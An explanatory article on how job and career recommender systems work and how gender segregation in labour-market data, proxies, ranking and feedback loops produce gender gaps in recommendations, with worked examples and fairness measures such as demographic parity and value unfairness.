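# Gender bias in job and career recommender systems: where it comes from and how well the fixes work

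## How job and career recommenders work

A job recommender is software that ranks jobs, occupations or fields of study for a person and shows the highest-ranked ones. Job boards such as Indeed, professional networks such as LinkedIn and public employment services (state agencies that help unemployed people find work) use these systems, as do social networks that place job ads in users' feeds. Similar systems suggest college majors to students, and some people now ask a chatbot what work would suit them. Most job recommenders learn from interaction data, which are records of the jobs earlier users clicked, liked, applied for or took. Women and men have tended to do different work, so these records differ by gender, and a system that follows them closely may show different jobs to a woman and a man with the same qualifications. In this setting, gender bias means such differences in recommendations,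 not all of which are plainly unfair, since some follow from what the person asked for.

Other recruitment software works in the opposite direction and ranks candidates for a recruiter. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of such software, Zhao and Wei (2026) warn against treating the two as one "match score", because they have different users, inputs and consequences. A biased ranking of candidates can prevent a woman from getting a job she applied for, whereas a biased job recommender acts earlier, and she may never learn that the job existed. Methods often carry over between the two, but findings about recruiters' shortlists are not evidence about what job seekers see.

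### Collaborative filtering and content-based matching

Every job recommender computes a score for each pair of a person and a job, sorts the jobs by score and shows the first few. Recommenders differ in how they compute the score.

Collaborative filtering recommends jobs to a person based on what people with similar records chose. Suppose a bookkeeper has applied for three jobs, and most people who applied for the same three also applied for a fourth, in payroll. The system then recommends the payroll job, without needing any information about what payroll work is. It can't recommend a newly posted ad this way, because nobody has applied for it yet. Mashayekhi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A challenge-based survey of e-recruitment recommendation systems*, note that this "cold start" problem is worse for jobs than for most products. A vacancy usually disappears once the employer has filled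 it, and the next one with the same title enters the system as a new item.

Content-based matching recommends jobs whose text and attributes resemble the person's profile, so it can rank a new ad immediately. *Developing an Intelligent Job Recommendation System Using Semantic Retrieval* (Al Awad and Omar, 2026) describes a system that uses only this method. It compares job title, location, seniority, industry and a few other fields, and uses no record of user behavior. It combines word overlap with a language model that can match two differently worded titles for the same work.

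In the simplest designs, experts decide how much weight each attribute gets. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, ran field experiments with the French public employment service and built one such system from the service's own criteria. Occupation and skills each get a weight of 0.332, the distance a person will travel gets 0.1, the lowest acceptable wage gets 0.066, and several smaller items share the rest. An ad that matches only the person's occupation and skills, but matches both perfectly, scores 0.664. Most content-based systems instead learn the weights from past applications or hires, so they can pick up the habits of earlier applicants and employers even if they compare only profiles and ads.

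Large platforms mostly combine the two methods. Bied and colleagues compare designs that differ as much in what they predict as in how they predict it.

| System | Method | What it predicts | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Collaborative and content-based | Applications, saved ads | Vacancies |
| Indeed | Collaborative, content-based and expert rules | Clicks, applications | Vacancies |
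| CareerBuilder | Content-based | Applications | Vacancies |
| Swedish employment service | Collaborative | Clicks | Vacancies |
| Danish employment service | Content-based | Hires | Occupations |
| Dutch employment service | Content-based and expert rules | Hires | Occupations |
| Swiss employment service | Expert rules | Fit with skills profile | Occupations |

### Embeddings

Modern versions of both methods usually use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model learns to represent a user, a job or a word, so that similar things get similar numbers. With two numbers per item, a person might have the embedding (0.9, 0.1), a bookkeeping job (0.8, 0.2) and a roofing job (0.1, 0.9). A common way to compare two embeddings is to multiply them position by position and add the results. For this person, bookkeeping scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and roofing scores 0.18, so bookkeeping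 ranks first.

Real embeddings are much longer. One of the French systems uses 872 numbers for each job seeker and 872 for each vacancy, plus a learned table of how strongly each job-seeker number goes with each vacancy number. Training adjusts all of these until the job a person got scores higher than the jobs they did not get. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a LinkedIn system that feeds the full text of profiles, résumés and job ads to a language model with seven billion parameters. The team adjusted the model to distinguish member-job pairs where the member applied from pairs where the member did not. Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers in either system.

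### What the interaction data leave out

Job boards learn mostly from clicks, saved ads and applications, which researchers call implicit feedback because users never state an opinion. A click shows at least some interest, but a missing click is not a refusal, because the person may never have seen the ad. In *Recommending Dream Jobs in a Biased Real World*, Fawaz (2019), technical lead of LinkedIn's job recommendation team, points out that members can respond only to the ads the current system displays, and that they click more on ads near the top. The data used to train the next model therefore reflects both users' choices and how the previous model selected and ranked the ads. Collecting more data in the same way does not fix this.

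Training still needs negative examples, so developers create them. LinkedIn's engineers label a member-job pair 1 if the member applied and 0 otherwise, while the French researchers draw negative examples at random from vacancies that did not lead to a hire. Some of these negative examples must be jobs the person would gladly have taken.

Clicks are plentiful but weak signals. Applications are stronger, since people usually weigh their qualifications and prospects before applying, but at LinkedIn they are 16 times rarer than skips or clicks. Hires are the strongest signal, because both sides agreed, and by far the rarest. In one French regional dataset covering 2019 to mid-2022, 1.2 million job seekers and 2.2 million ads produced 285,992 observed hires, or about one for every nine million possible pairs, though many of those pairs could never have matched because the ad closed before the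 person registered. This sparsity problem also affects systems that suggest occupations, because most people have a single occupation to learn from. The same people may have left hundreds of likes on a social network, so designers can learn embeddings from the likes first and then use them to predict occupations. Doing so also carries over whatever information about gender the likes contain.

### One job seeker, two stages

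Scoring every open vacancy with a slow but accurate model would take too long, so large systems work in stages. For example, an accounts clerk in Lyon might register with the employment service and ask for full-time work within 20 kilometres of home. *Fairness in job recommendations* (Bied, Gaillac and colleagues, 2023) describes MUSE, a research system that would process the clerk's request in two stages.

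In the first stage, retrieval, a fast model turns the clerk's profile into an embedding, using the desired occupation and wage, location, skills, schooling and the text of the CV. It compares this with the embeddings of the ads and keeps the closest 1,000. In tests, 82.25% of the jobs that people got were among the ads kept. The later stages could not recommend the remaining 18% or so because retrieval had already removed them.

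In the second stage, ranking, a slower model evaluates each of the 1,000 ads together with the clerk's profile and details specific to the pair, such as the distance between home and workplace and the score from the first stage. It estimates how likely each pair is to end in a hire and sorts the ads by that estimate. The clerk sees perhaps the first ten or twenty. Rearranging the final list to correct a gender gap can promote only ads that the first stage retrieved.

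### Measuring accuracy

Developers test a recommender by hiding some past outcomes from it and then checking how high it ranks them. Studies often use three measures.

Recall@k is the share of jobs people got (or chose) that appear among the system's top k suggestions. If 200 people found work, and 70 of them got a job that was in their top 20, recall@20 is 35%. MUSE's recall@20 is also 35%, and its recall@50 is 49%. When a person has several relevant jobs, recall@k is the share of those jobs that appear in the top k. Someone who applied for four jobs, three of which appear in the top ten, has a recall@10 of 75%.

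The hit ratio is less strict. It measures only whether the top k contains at least one relevant job, so the same person counts as a full hit. If eight out of ten people have such a job in their list, the hit ratio is 0.8. When each person has exactly one relevant job to find, recall@k and the hit ratio are equal.

Unlike those two measures, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) distinguishes first place from tenth. A relevant job at position r scores 1/log₂(r + 1) points, which is 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.5 in third and 0.43 in fourth. NDCG is the list's total divided by the highest total possible. If a list has two relevant jobs, in first and fourth place, its total is 1.43. Putting them first and second would give 1.63, so NDCG is 1.43/1.63, or about 0.88.

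Scores from different studies can rarely be compared directly. Al Awad and Omar report an NDCG of 0.95 over the top ten, against MUSE's 35%, but their system uses only the fields of job postings, while MUSE has to find the one job that a particular person went on to get. A more serious limitation is that all three measures reward agreement with past outcomes. If few women in the test data became electricians, a system that hardly ever recommends electrical work to women loses almost nothing on any of the measures.

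### Why a labour market is two-sided

Recommending jobs differs from recommending films because an employer hires only one applicant, or a few, while a million people can watch the same film. Mashayekhi and colleagues draw several consequences from this. A recommendation succeeds only if the job seeker applies and the employer then makes an offer. A good recommendation needs both suitability (skills, diplomas, experience) and preference, which are separate things. Job seekers also compete, so sending the same attractive ad to thousands of people lowers each person's chances.

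Bied and colleagues express the first two points as a formula. In their model, the value of showing someone a vacancy is the probability that the person applies, multiplied by the probability that the employer hires them if they apply, multiplied by the average gain from getting the job among those who would apply. If a job seeker is equally likely to apply for two jobs and would gain equally from either, but has a 2% chance of being hired for one and a 6% chance for the other, the second ad is worth three times as much to them. A system that predicts only applications would rank the two equally.

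The jobs people want are often very different from the jobs they are likely to get. The researchers compared the expert-weighted system, which roughly represents what people want, with a system that learned from hires. On average, the top vacancy in the hiring-based ranking came 2,027th in the preference-based ranking, and the top vacancy in the preference-based ranking came 4,403rd in the hiring-based one. In the first experiment, in 2022, 18,947 job seekers each saw ten ads. They clicked on 4.2% of the ads from the preference-based list, and an even blend of the two rankings raised that by 0.64 percentage points. In the 2023 experiment, with 30,973 participants, a system that predicts applications drew about twice as many applications as the preference-based list, as did a system that adds application and preference signals to hiring predictions. It is much less clear whether the recommendations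 also led to more jobs, since the first experiment yielded only three hires from the recommended ads.

A gender gap can enter a recommender through the behavior of job seekers or employers. Clicks and applications reflect job seekers' preferences, some of which may have been shaped by the discrimination they expect. Hires also reflect employers' decisions. A designer who switches from predicting clicks to predicting hires therefore gets a stronger signal of a real match, but also picks up any bias in employers' choices.

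### How divided work is by gender

The interaction data can be no more gender-mixed than the labour market they come from. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey*, women held 77.2 million of 163.0 million jobs in the United States in the third quarter of 2026, or 47%. Many occupations are far from that average. In the bureau's 2025 annual figures, women make up 97.1% of preschool and kindergarten teachers, 93.2% of childcare workers and 87.3% of registered nurses, but 11.2% of mechanical engineers, 3.5% of electricians and 3.1% of carpenters. Nursing and truck driving (a category that includes driver/sales workers) each employ about 3.5 million people, but nursing employs roughly eleven times as many women.

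France shows a similar division. In Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, the region that supplied the MUSE data, Insee, the national statistics institute, finds that mixed occupations are a minority and that nearly half of employed women work in twelve occupations. Change is slow and uneven. Insee's *Une féminisation croissante des métiers en Île-de-France* (2025) reports that the share of women rose in 54 of 87 occupations in the Paris region between 2010 and 2021, while their share of total employment barely moved, from 48.9% to 49.2%. The Centre Hubertine Auclert, a French gender-equality organisation, puts the national segregation index at 56 in 1983 and 52 in 2011. An index of 52 means that about 52% of women (or of men) would have to change occupation for women and men to be distributed across occupations in the same way.

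## How gender imbalance in the data reaches the recommendations

A job recommender can treat women and men differently without any instruction to do so. Women and men tend to work in different jobs, which shapes the outcomes a model learns to predict, the information it has about each person, and the wording of ads and CVs. A model may also fit one gender worse because it has fewer examples of that gender to learn from. Its suggestions then influence the data used to train the next model. The following example uses an invented population of 100 women, 10 of them engineers, and 100 men, 30 of them engineers.

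### Labels from a segregated market

Every training example has a label, typically 1 if the person took the job and 0 if not. Training adjusts the model until its predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. MUSE, the French research system, does this by minimising a standard quantity called cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ [y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

Here y is the label, ŷ is the predicted probability, and the sum runs over all examples. Suppose a model's only input is gender, so it must give all 100 women the same score p. Their part of the loss is −[10 log p + 90 log(1 − p)], which is smallest at p = 0.10, the share of women who are engineers. For the men, the best score is 0.30. Scoring everyone at 0.20 would raise the total loss from 93.6 to 100.1 (with natural logarithms). Training that minimizes the loss therefore gives women a lower engineering score than men, even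 if every label is accurate.

Real labels show the same division. Fawaz cites a study by LinkedIn's economists in which hiring leaned toward women in health care and in government, education and non-profit work, and toward men in technology and telecommunications. Job seekers' stated preferences explain only part of such differences. Bied and colleagues compared French job seekers with the same search criteria and qualifications, and found that among those who got work, women were 14.1 percentage points less likely than men to get it in a male-dominated occupation, defined as one where women make up under 20% of job seekers. A model trained on these hires can learn this remaining difference as well as the part that stated preferences explain.

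### What an application or a hire stands for

Someone who does not apply for a job may dislike it, may expect a rejection, or may never have seen the ad. The label is 0 in all three cases. The job-search model that Bied and colleagues built for their field experiments shows how an expected rejection can look like a lack of interest. In that model, a person applies only if the job is worth more to them than a threshold:

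U* = A + C/p

A depends mainly on what the person can expect from continuing to search, C combines the burden of applying with the burden of being turned down, and p is the chance of being hired. If C is 1, a person with a 10% chance will apply only if the job is worth at least 10 units more than A, and a person with a 5% chance only if it is worth at least 20 more. A woman who likes a job as much as a man does, but expects half his chance of getting it, may therefore rationally skip it. In the French experiments, both a job's appeal and the inverse of the hiring probability strongly predicted who applied. The model assumes that people know their chances, but undue pessimism would deter them in the same way. The experiments did not test whether women and men have different expectations.

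Data on who views a job ad and who then applies bear more directly on the gender question. *A Job Application Gender Gap*, by the University of Pittsburgh economists Dor Morag, David Huffman and Alistair Wilson, reports initial findings from such data. It appeared in June 2023 on the website of Phenom, the recruitment-software company that supplied the data. The economists inferred gender from first names and calculated what share of viewers went on to apply.

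| Occupation | Women's share of the workforce | Male viewers who applied | Female viewers who applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and repair workers | 5% | 52% | 19% |
| Mechanical engineers | 8% | 54% | 39% |
| Customer service representatives | 65% | 54% | 53% |

The maintenance figures come from 304 men, 157 of whom applied, and 57 women, 11 of whom applied. These numbers are small, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Women were 16% of the people who viewed these ads and under 7% of those who applied. Their share of the positive examples would therefore be more than twice as large in a recommender trained on views as in one trained on applications. The study is still preliminary. In September 2023 Morag told WorkLife (2023) that the team was still "mapping and quantifying the factors" behind the gap.

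Newer company figures show a similar pattern. JobLeads, a job-search platform, analysed 881,776 American users in the last quarter of 2025, according to HRreview's *Women undervalue themselves before hiring begins, new data reveals*. Women clicked on listings at 99% of men's rate, but BenefitsPRO's *Salary transparency cited as critical tool to close 9.5% gender expectation gap* (2026) reports that among users who clicked on at least one job, 81% of women and 94% of men applied for at least one. The median salary of the jobs women applied for was also $12,667 lower than that of the jobs men applied for. These figures cover professional and executive roles and do not compare women and men who viewed the same ads, so they are weaker evidence than the Pittsburgh data of what happens between viewing an ad and applying.

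None of this shows why women hold back, though preference is probably part of the reason. Morag and colleagues cite surveys in which female college seniors would give up 7.3% of their salary for flexible working arrangements, compared with 1.1% for men, so some women may not apply when a job description indicates rigid hours. *Do Women Choose Different Jobs from Men* (2012), a study of managerial workers by Barbulescu and Bidwell, proposes three influences on where people apply: how they value a job's rewards, whether they identify with the job, and whether they expect to succeed. Only the first is a preference in the ordinary sense, but a missing application looks the same in a recommender's data whichever of the three caused it.

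Employers add a further difference, in some markets openly. Kuhn, Shen and Zhang studied a Chinese job board where ads could ask for men or for women. A request for men lowered the female share of applicants by 15 percentage points, and a request for women raised it by 25. When people applied to jobs advertised for the other gender, their chance of a callback fell by 24% for men and 43% for women. The two effects multiply. For example, if half of the equally interested women don't apply, and those who do are 43% less likely to hear back, women get about 29 callbacks for every 100 that men get (0.5 × 0.57 = 0.285).

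Elsewhere, most of the difference seems to arise before the employer decides. Lochner and Merkl (2023), in *Gender-Specific Application Behavior, Matching, and the Residual Gender Earnings Gap*, find that German women are much less likely than men to apply to high-wage firms for jobs that demand a lot of flexibility from the worker, but are equally likely to get the job once they apply. Barbulescu told HRZone that her study found no sign of women receiving fewer offers once they had applied. In LinkedIn's data for 2018, women who applied were 16% more likely than men to be hired. The World Economic Forum (2019) suggests that women may hold back unless they meet most of the stated criteria, or may be more selective. *The Gender Application Gap*, which covers everyone receiving unemployment insurance in Denmark, finds large differences in where similar women and men apply. These differences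 are enough to explain over 70% of the wage gap that remains after accounting for other characteristics.

The French data fit this pattern too. Among comparable people, the gender gap in male-dominated occupations is 14.2 percentage points in applications and 14.1 in hires, although the two figures come from somewhat different samples.

Equal hiring rates do not prove that employers are fair. If only the best-qualified women apply, an unbiased employer should hire them more often than men, so equal rates could conceal discrimination. Women may also not apply to employers they correctly expect to reject them. The discrimination then appears in the application data and not in the hiring data. No choice of label therefore lets a designer separate job seekers' preferences from employers' discrimination.

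### Proxies: how gender survives the deletion of the gender field

Leaving gender out of a model's input doesn't remove all information about it, because gender can be partly inferred from other data, known as proxies. MUSE has no gender field, but Bied and colleagues could predict job seekers' gender with about 88% accuracy from items such as education, desired occupation and wage, experience, location and whether the person wanted part-time work. Guessing would have been right about half the time, since there were about as many women as men. A CV can contain many such proxies even if the name is removed.

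Proxies for gender can be unrelated to work. In *Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering*, Islam, Keya and colleagues (2020) recommend college majors based on the Facebook pages people liked. They first train a model to predict likes, then reuse its user embeddings to predict majors. They warn that, for example, women are more likely to like the Barbie doll's page and less likely to study computer science, so liking the page can lower a user's computer science score even if it is irrelevant to the subject.

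In the invented population, suppose 80 of the 100 women and 20 of the 100 men like a certain page, and that within each gender, engineers like it as often as everyone else. Liking the page can then help predict whether someone is an engineer only by indicating their gender.

| | Women | Men | Engineers in total | Model's engineering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked the page | 80 (8 engineers) | 20 (6 engineers) | 14 of 100 | 14% |
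| Did not like it | 20 (2 engineers) | 80 (24 engineers) | 26 of 100 | 26% |

A model given data on who likes the page, but not on gender, will score engineering at 14% for people who like the page and 26% for everyone else. Scoring everyone at 20% gives a loss of 100.1, and these scores lower it to 97.8, so training leads the model to use the page. The average woman's score is 0.8 × 14% + 0.2 × 26% = 16.4%, and the average man's is 0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 26% = 23.6%. The real shares are 10% and 30%, so the gap in the model's scores is 7.2 percentage points, compared with a real gap of 20. The model's gap is smaller because each group contains both women and men. The 20 men who like the page raise that group's score, and the 20 women who do not like it lower the other group's score.

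### Averaging narrows the gap and ranking widens it

The system shows each user a short list of occupations rather than their probabilities. If another occupation scores 20% for everyone and competes with engineering for the last place on the list, engineering ranks higher for everyone who did not like the page and lower for everyone who did. The system therefore recommends engineering to 20 women and 80 men. A 7.2-point gap in average scores has become a 60-point gap in recommendations, three times the gap in the data.

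The errors fall mostly on the women who would have wanted the recommendation. Of the 10 female engineers, 8 like the page, so the system recommends engineering only to the other 2, compared with 24 of the 30 male engineers.

Better proxies bring the result closer to that of a model that is given gender directly. The table adds a page that 95 women and 5 men like.

| What the model knows | Average score, women | Average score, men | Women recommended engineering | Men recommended engineering |
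|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gender nor any page | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Page liked by 80 women, 20 men | 16.4% | 23.6% | 20 | 80 |
| Page liked by 95 women, 5 men | 11.9% | 28.1% | 5 | 95 |
| Gender | 10% | 30% | 0 | 100 |

The two groups here are equal in size and have mirrored like rates, so the gap in average scores equals the real gap multiplied by the square of the difference in like rates. That gives 20 × 0.6² = 7.2 points for the 80/20 page and 20 × 0.9² = 16.2 points for the 95/5 page. A user with hundreds of likes gives the model many weak clues, which together can work like one strong clue.

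Researchers call it bias amplification when the gender gap in a system's output exceeds the gap in its training data. In the example, whether the system amplifies bias depends on the measure. The gap shrinks from 20 points in the data to 7.2 in average scores, but grows to 60 in recommendation rates. Women make up 25% of engineers and 20% of the people who are recommended engineering, which is a mild amplification. The gap in recommendation rates would disappear if the competing occupation scored 10%, because everybody would see engineering, or 30%, because nobody would. If the system instead showed engineering with a probability equal to each person's score, the gap would be 7.2 points.

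Amplification can also start earlier, in training. Islam and colleagues warn that a model trained on very few labels per person tends to overfit, or memorise chance patterns in its training data, and that overfitting often strengthens stereotypes.

Real systems do not always amplify gender gaps. Bied and colleagues looked at the top ad that MUSE recommends, again comparing people with the same search criteria and qualifications. Women's top ad was 5.8 percentage points less likely than men's to be in a male-dominated occupation, while the gap in actual hires was 14.1 points. The gap in weekly hours was also smaller, at 0.7 hours compared with 1.1 in hires. The researchers found the result for occupations surprising. Because MUSE does not see gender, averaging like that shown above may partly explain it, but they did not test this. MUSE also ranks many thousands of separate vacancies using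 hundreds of details about each person, so it has no single cutoff at which a small difference in score decides the outcome.

### Gendered wording in ads and CVs

Systems that compare text embeddings can pick up gender from the wording of CVs and job ads. If women's CVs mention the parents' association more often, and ads for jobs that women have usually held mention assisting colleagues more often, a model trained on past applications may learn to associate the two phrases. It can then give a woman's CV a higher score for an assistant's job even if neither the CV nor the ad states a gender. A general-purpose language model may also bring in stereotypes from the text used in its initial training, before it was given any job ads.

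Simpler methods have a similar weakness. Many systems weight each word by its rarity, typically using the logarithm of the total number of ads divided by the number that contain the word. If "communication" occurs in half of all ads, its weight is log 2, or 0.69. If "maternity leave" occurs in one ad in a hundred, its weight is log 100, or 4.6, so one mention counts almost seven times as much. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, suggest this may be one reason why stereotypically female wording was by far the best predictor of which ads only women saw on China's four largest job boards. Stereotypically male terms tend to occur in all kinds of ads, so they distinguish less between them. The researchers could not inspect the boards' software, which also used people's declared gender, so the finding does not show how much information about gender the text alone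 would carry.

*Foundation Models at Work* (2025) tests text embeddings more directly. It compares two versions of each candidate's profile, one with an added sentence stating the person's gender and one without, and checks how the mix of women and men matched to each job title changes. This isolates the effect of stating gender explicitly, but the test concerns candidates ranked for recruiters and provides little evidence about subtler clues in a CV.

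The evidence suggests that gendered wording in job ads hardly changes what people do. Castilla and Rho analysed 296,000 American job postings and 487,000 job seekers, counting words such as "compassionate" and "flexible" as feminine and "aggressive" and "decisive" as masculine. According to WIA Report's *Study Finds That Altering Gender-Based Language in Job Postings Does Little* (2023), how feminine an ad's wording was made only a tiny difference to women's responses. The researchers also ran an experiment in which 2,500 job seekers each saw one of three job descriptions that differed in their gendered wording. Castilla told Lab Manager that the wording had "no effects that matter in practice" on how women and men behave.

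This is a serious objection to the common advice to rewrite ads in neutral language, and to the suggestion by Morag and colleagues that masculine wording might explain the gap they found. Wording can still affect a recommender, because a text model uses every word in an ad, while job seekers can ignore the word "aggressive" and still apply. Explicit requests for one gender, by contrast, do change who applies. *Words Matter* (Chaturvedi, Mahajan and Siddique, 2022) studied 157,888 ads on an Indian job portal, with 6.45 million applications, and found that explicit requests explain 7% of the gender wage gap in applications after controlling for location and occupation. Where employers are still allowed to make such requests, an ad's text reflects both stereotypes and the employer's intention.

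### The smaller group

Training minimises the total error over all examples, so a pattern that holds for many people counts for more than one that holds for a few. Suppose that 100 users took an online programming course, 90 men and 10 women, and that 36 of the men (40%) and 7 of the women (70%) then became programmers. A model that can't distinguish the women from the men gives everyone the overall rate of 43%, which is 3 points too high for the men and 27 points too low for the women. The women were more likely than the men to become programmers, but the model gives them a rate close to the men's because there are so few women in the data.

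A model that can tell the groups apart still has to estimate the women's rate from only 10 people, which makes the estimate unreliable. If two of the seven female programmers had happened to choose something else, the estimate would be 50% instead of 70%. The same change among the men would lower their rate by about 2 points. The problem is worst for rare combinations, such as women in roofing or men in childcare.

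Whether men or women are the smaller group depends on the dataset. Islam and colleagues test their method on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings that lists occupations for 3,558 men and 1,362 women, and on Facebook data that list college majors for 8,309 women and 5,053 men. The Facebook users are spread over 169 majors, an average of 79 people per major. Even though most of these users are women, some majors could have too few women for the model to learn much about them.

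MUSE is a counterexample to the simple argument that recommendations are worse for women. Its recall@20 is 36.6% for women and 33.3% for men, and its recall is slightly higher for women at every list length that Bied and colleagues tried. Women made up 53% of the people hired in the test period, so they were not a minority. The researchers think distance may explain the difference in recall, because women tend to take jobs closer to home, which makes their choices easier to predict.

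Recall was higher for women, but their recommendations fitted what they had asked for less well than men's did. The researchers measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the top ad fitted a person's stated wishes on occupation, pay, contract, hours and travel. Women's ads scored 0.028 lower than men's, and 0.011 lower among people with the same criteria and qualifications. Both results can hold because recall measures whether a system finds the job a person took, even if that job was a compromise, and the jobs women took also fitted their wishes less well.

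### When the next model learns from the last one's suggestions

Recommendations change how job seekers behave. In field experiments by Bied and colleagues, the newer ranking methods drew substantially more clicks and applications than the original ones. A job board that retrains its model on such applications creates a feedback loop. Fawaz describes a possible "vicious circle" at LinkedIn, in which biased recommendations reinforce the biases in society that produced them, but does not measure it.

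The invented population can illustrate one turn of the loop. Take a new group of 200 people with the same likes and underlying interest in engineering as the first. Assume that seeing engineering among the recommendations raises a person's chance of becoming an engineer by 5 percentage points, and that seeing other occupations instead lowers it by 5. The existing model recommends engineering to the 20 women and 80 men who did not like the page. Among the women, 15% of those 20 and 5% of the other 80 become engineers, for a total of 7, compared with 10 in the first group. Among the men, 35% of those 80 and 25% of the other 20 become engineers, for a total of 33, compared with 30 in the first group.

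A new model trained on this group will score engineering at 9% for people who like the page and 31% for those who do not, compared with 14% and 26% before. The gap between the average woman's score and the average man's grows from 7.2 to 13.2 points. At first, liking the page was unrelated to engineering within each gender, but because of the earlier model, women who did not like it are now three times as likely to be engineers as women who did. A developer who checked whether the page predicts careers among women would therefore find that it does.

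The gap can stay the same size despite the feedback loop. If each new group starts with the same interests and the effect of a recommendation stays at 5 points, the system keeps recommending engineering to the same kinds of people, and the totals stay at 7 and 33. The gap would keep growing only if something else carried the change from one group to the next, for example if young women judged engineering by how many women already did it.

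Field evidence on such loops in job recommendation is scarce. The best comes from Zhang and Kuhn, who created 1,120 pairs of profiles on the four Chinese boards, identical except for gender and a first name to match. Each profile repeatedly applied to the top ten jobs on its list over several weeks. In that time, the share of recommended jobs that differed between the male and female profiles in a pair rose from 9.7% to 17.6%. The gap in stereotypically female wording grew from just over 0.04 standard deviations to over 0.10. The other five characteristics, including pay and the experience required, showed no significant trend.

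Part of the growth may have come from recruiters. For the first two weeks the profiles were inactive, and only recruiters could act, by searching for and opening them. During that time the share of differing jobs rose to 12.2%. The gap in female wording also grew, but not significantly (p = 0.105). Profiles that recruiters viewed more often went on to show larger wording gaps, and this relationship came entirely from views of the female profiles. A plausible explanation is that recruiters with stereotypically female jobs to fill opened more women's profiles, and the boards then recommended those jobs to those profiles.

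The wording gap kept growing after the profiles began to apply (p = 0.009), which is consistent with the boards suggesting jobs similar to those a person has already applied for. But recruiters were still active during those weeks and could also have contributed. To separate the two causes, the researchers compared lists collected seconds before and after a batch of applications, when recruiters had no time to respond. The lists diverged further, but the wording gap did not grow significantly, and the test had little statistical power. The evidence that workers' own applications widen the gap is therefore suggestive at best.

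The profiles also differed from real job seekers, who ignore many suggestions and can steer the system by applying elsewhere. More importantly, the experiment tracked how the boards responded to individual profiles over a few weeks. It did not measure what happens when a board retrains its model on data from millions of users whom the previous model influenced.

The evidence on retraining comes from simulations, almost none of which concern jobs. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues simulated users whose accepted recommendations became new training data. Popular items became more dominant, the system's estimate of users' tastes drifted, and the effect was generally stronger for users in the minority group. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes the same cycle in general terms. Skewed data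 lead to skewed recommendations, which alter users' choices and so skew the next data.

A feedback loop can create an imbalance where there was none. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a platform with two groups of users, where a new user replaces anyone who leaves. The platform settles into a state biased against one group, although that group was not under-represented at the start. Something similar could happen on a job board if women who get poor suggestions leave it, though the simulation does not model a labour market.

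The most realistic recent simulation is of recommendations for places to visit. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) uses real data on people's movements to simulate three years in which a recommender retrains every week, and compares this with the same recommender trained only once. This comparison separates the effect of the feedback loop from the effect of having a recommender at all. Retraining caused most of the disappearance of venues from people's visits and increased the differences between algorithms in how much they segregated residents by income. Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for gender and jobs. The loop could be weaker or stronger for jobs than for venues, because a vacancy closes once somebody fills it and an employer has to agree to the hire.

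*Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers* (2022) simulates an employment service that uses an algorithm to decide which job seekers get help, and tracks fairness between groups over time. The results do not carry over directly to job recommendations, because the algorithm allocates support and does not choose which jobs people see.

Feedback also makes fixes harder to test. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a systematic review, finds that researchers test most debiasing methods on a single round of training and evaluation. In simulations with many rounds of retraining, some methods that reduced bias at first later stopped working.

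## Measuring a gender gap in recommendations

The same recommender can look fair on one measure of gender bias and very unfair on another, because each measure assumes a different view of what is unfair. Some measures compare women's recommendations with men's, some compare them with the jobs women actually took, and others compare them with what an otherwise identical man would have seen.

The invented population from the preceding section shows how far the results can differ. It has 100 women, 10 of them engineers, and 100 men, 30 of them engineers. The model's only input is whether a person liked a certain page, which 80 of the women and 20 of the men did. The average engineering score is 16.4% for women and 23.6% for men, but the system recommends engineering to 20 women and 80 men.

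### Parity

Demographic parity requires a system to recommend a given job to women and men at the same rate:

P(recommended | woman) = P(recommended | man)

Any difference counts as unfair, whatever its cause. The rates in the example are 20% and 80%, so the parity gap is 60 percentage points.

Many studies apply the same idea to scores. Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, use the term non-parity for the difference between the two groups' average scores:

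non-parity = |average score for women − average score for men|

For engineering, the difference is |16.4 − 23.6| = 7.2 points. A study that reports only average scores can therefore miss most of the 60-point gap that users see.

Averaging scores over jobs can hide a gender gap completely. Vassøy and Langseth (2023), in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, distinguish global measures, which average the scores of all jobs before comparing the groups, from item-level measures, which compare the groups on each job and then average the sizes of the gaps. If women score 7.2 points lower than men for engineering and 7.2 points higher for nursing, the global gap is zero and the item-level gap is 7.2. If each person's scores add up to 100% across all occupations, the global gap is always zero, however segregated the recommendations are.

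Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a system can satisfy parity and still serve one group badly. Suppose it recommended engineering to 50 men, including all 30 male engineers, and to 50 women picked at random. The rates would match, but about half of the female engineers would not get the recommendation. Parity also rules out a perfect system, because recommending engineering to exactly the 40 engineers would produce a parity gap of 20 points. Yao and Huang add that parity is appropriate only where preferences are unrelated to gender, and that enforcing it elsewhere may seriously damage the recommendations.

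### Errors relative to past choices

Yao and Huang propose measures that compare scores with what people actually chose. Let W be the average score for women minus the share of women who chose the job, and let M be the same difference for men. In the example, W = 16.4 − 10 = 6.4 and M = 23.6 − 30 = −6.4. For a single job, two of the measures are:

value unfairness = |W − M| = |6.4 − (−6.4)| = 12.8 points

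absolute unfairness = ||W| − |M|| = |6.4 − 6.4| = 0

With several jobs, each measure is the average across jobs. Value unfairness is high when a system overrates a job for one gender and underrates it for the other. Absolute unfairness compares only the size of the errors, not their direction, so the example counts as fair. Under Yao and Huang's formulas, absolute unfairness can never exceed value unfairness, because ||W| − |M|| is never greater than |W − M|, though they suggest that it can be high while value unfairness is low.

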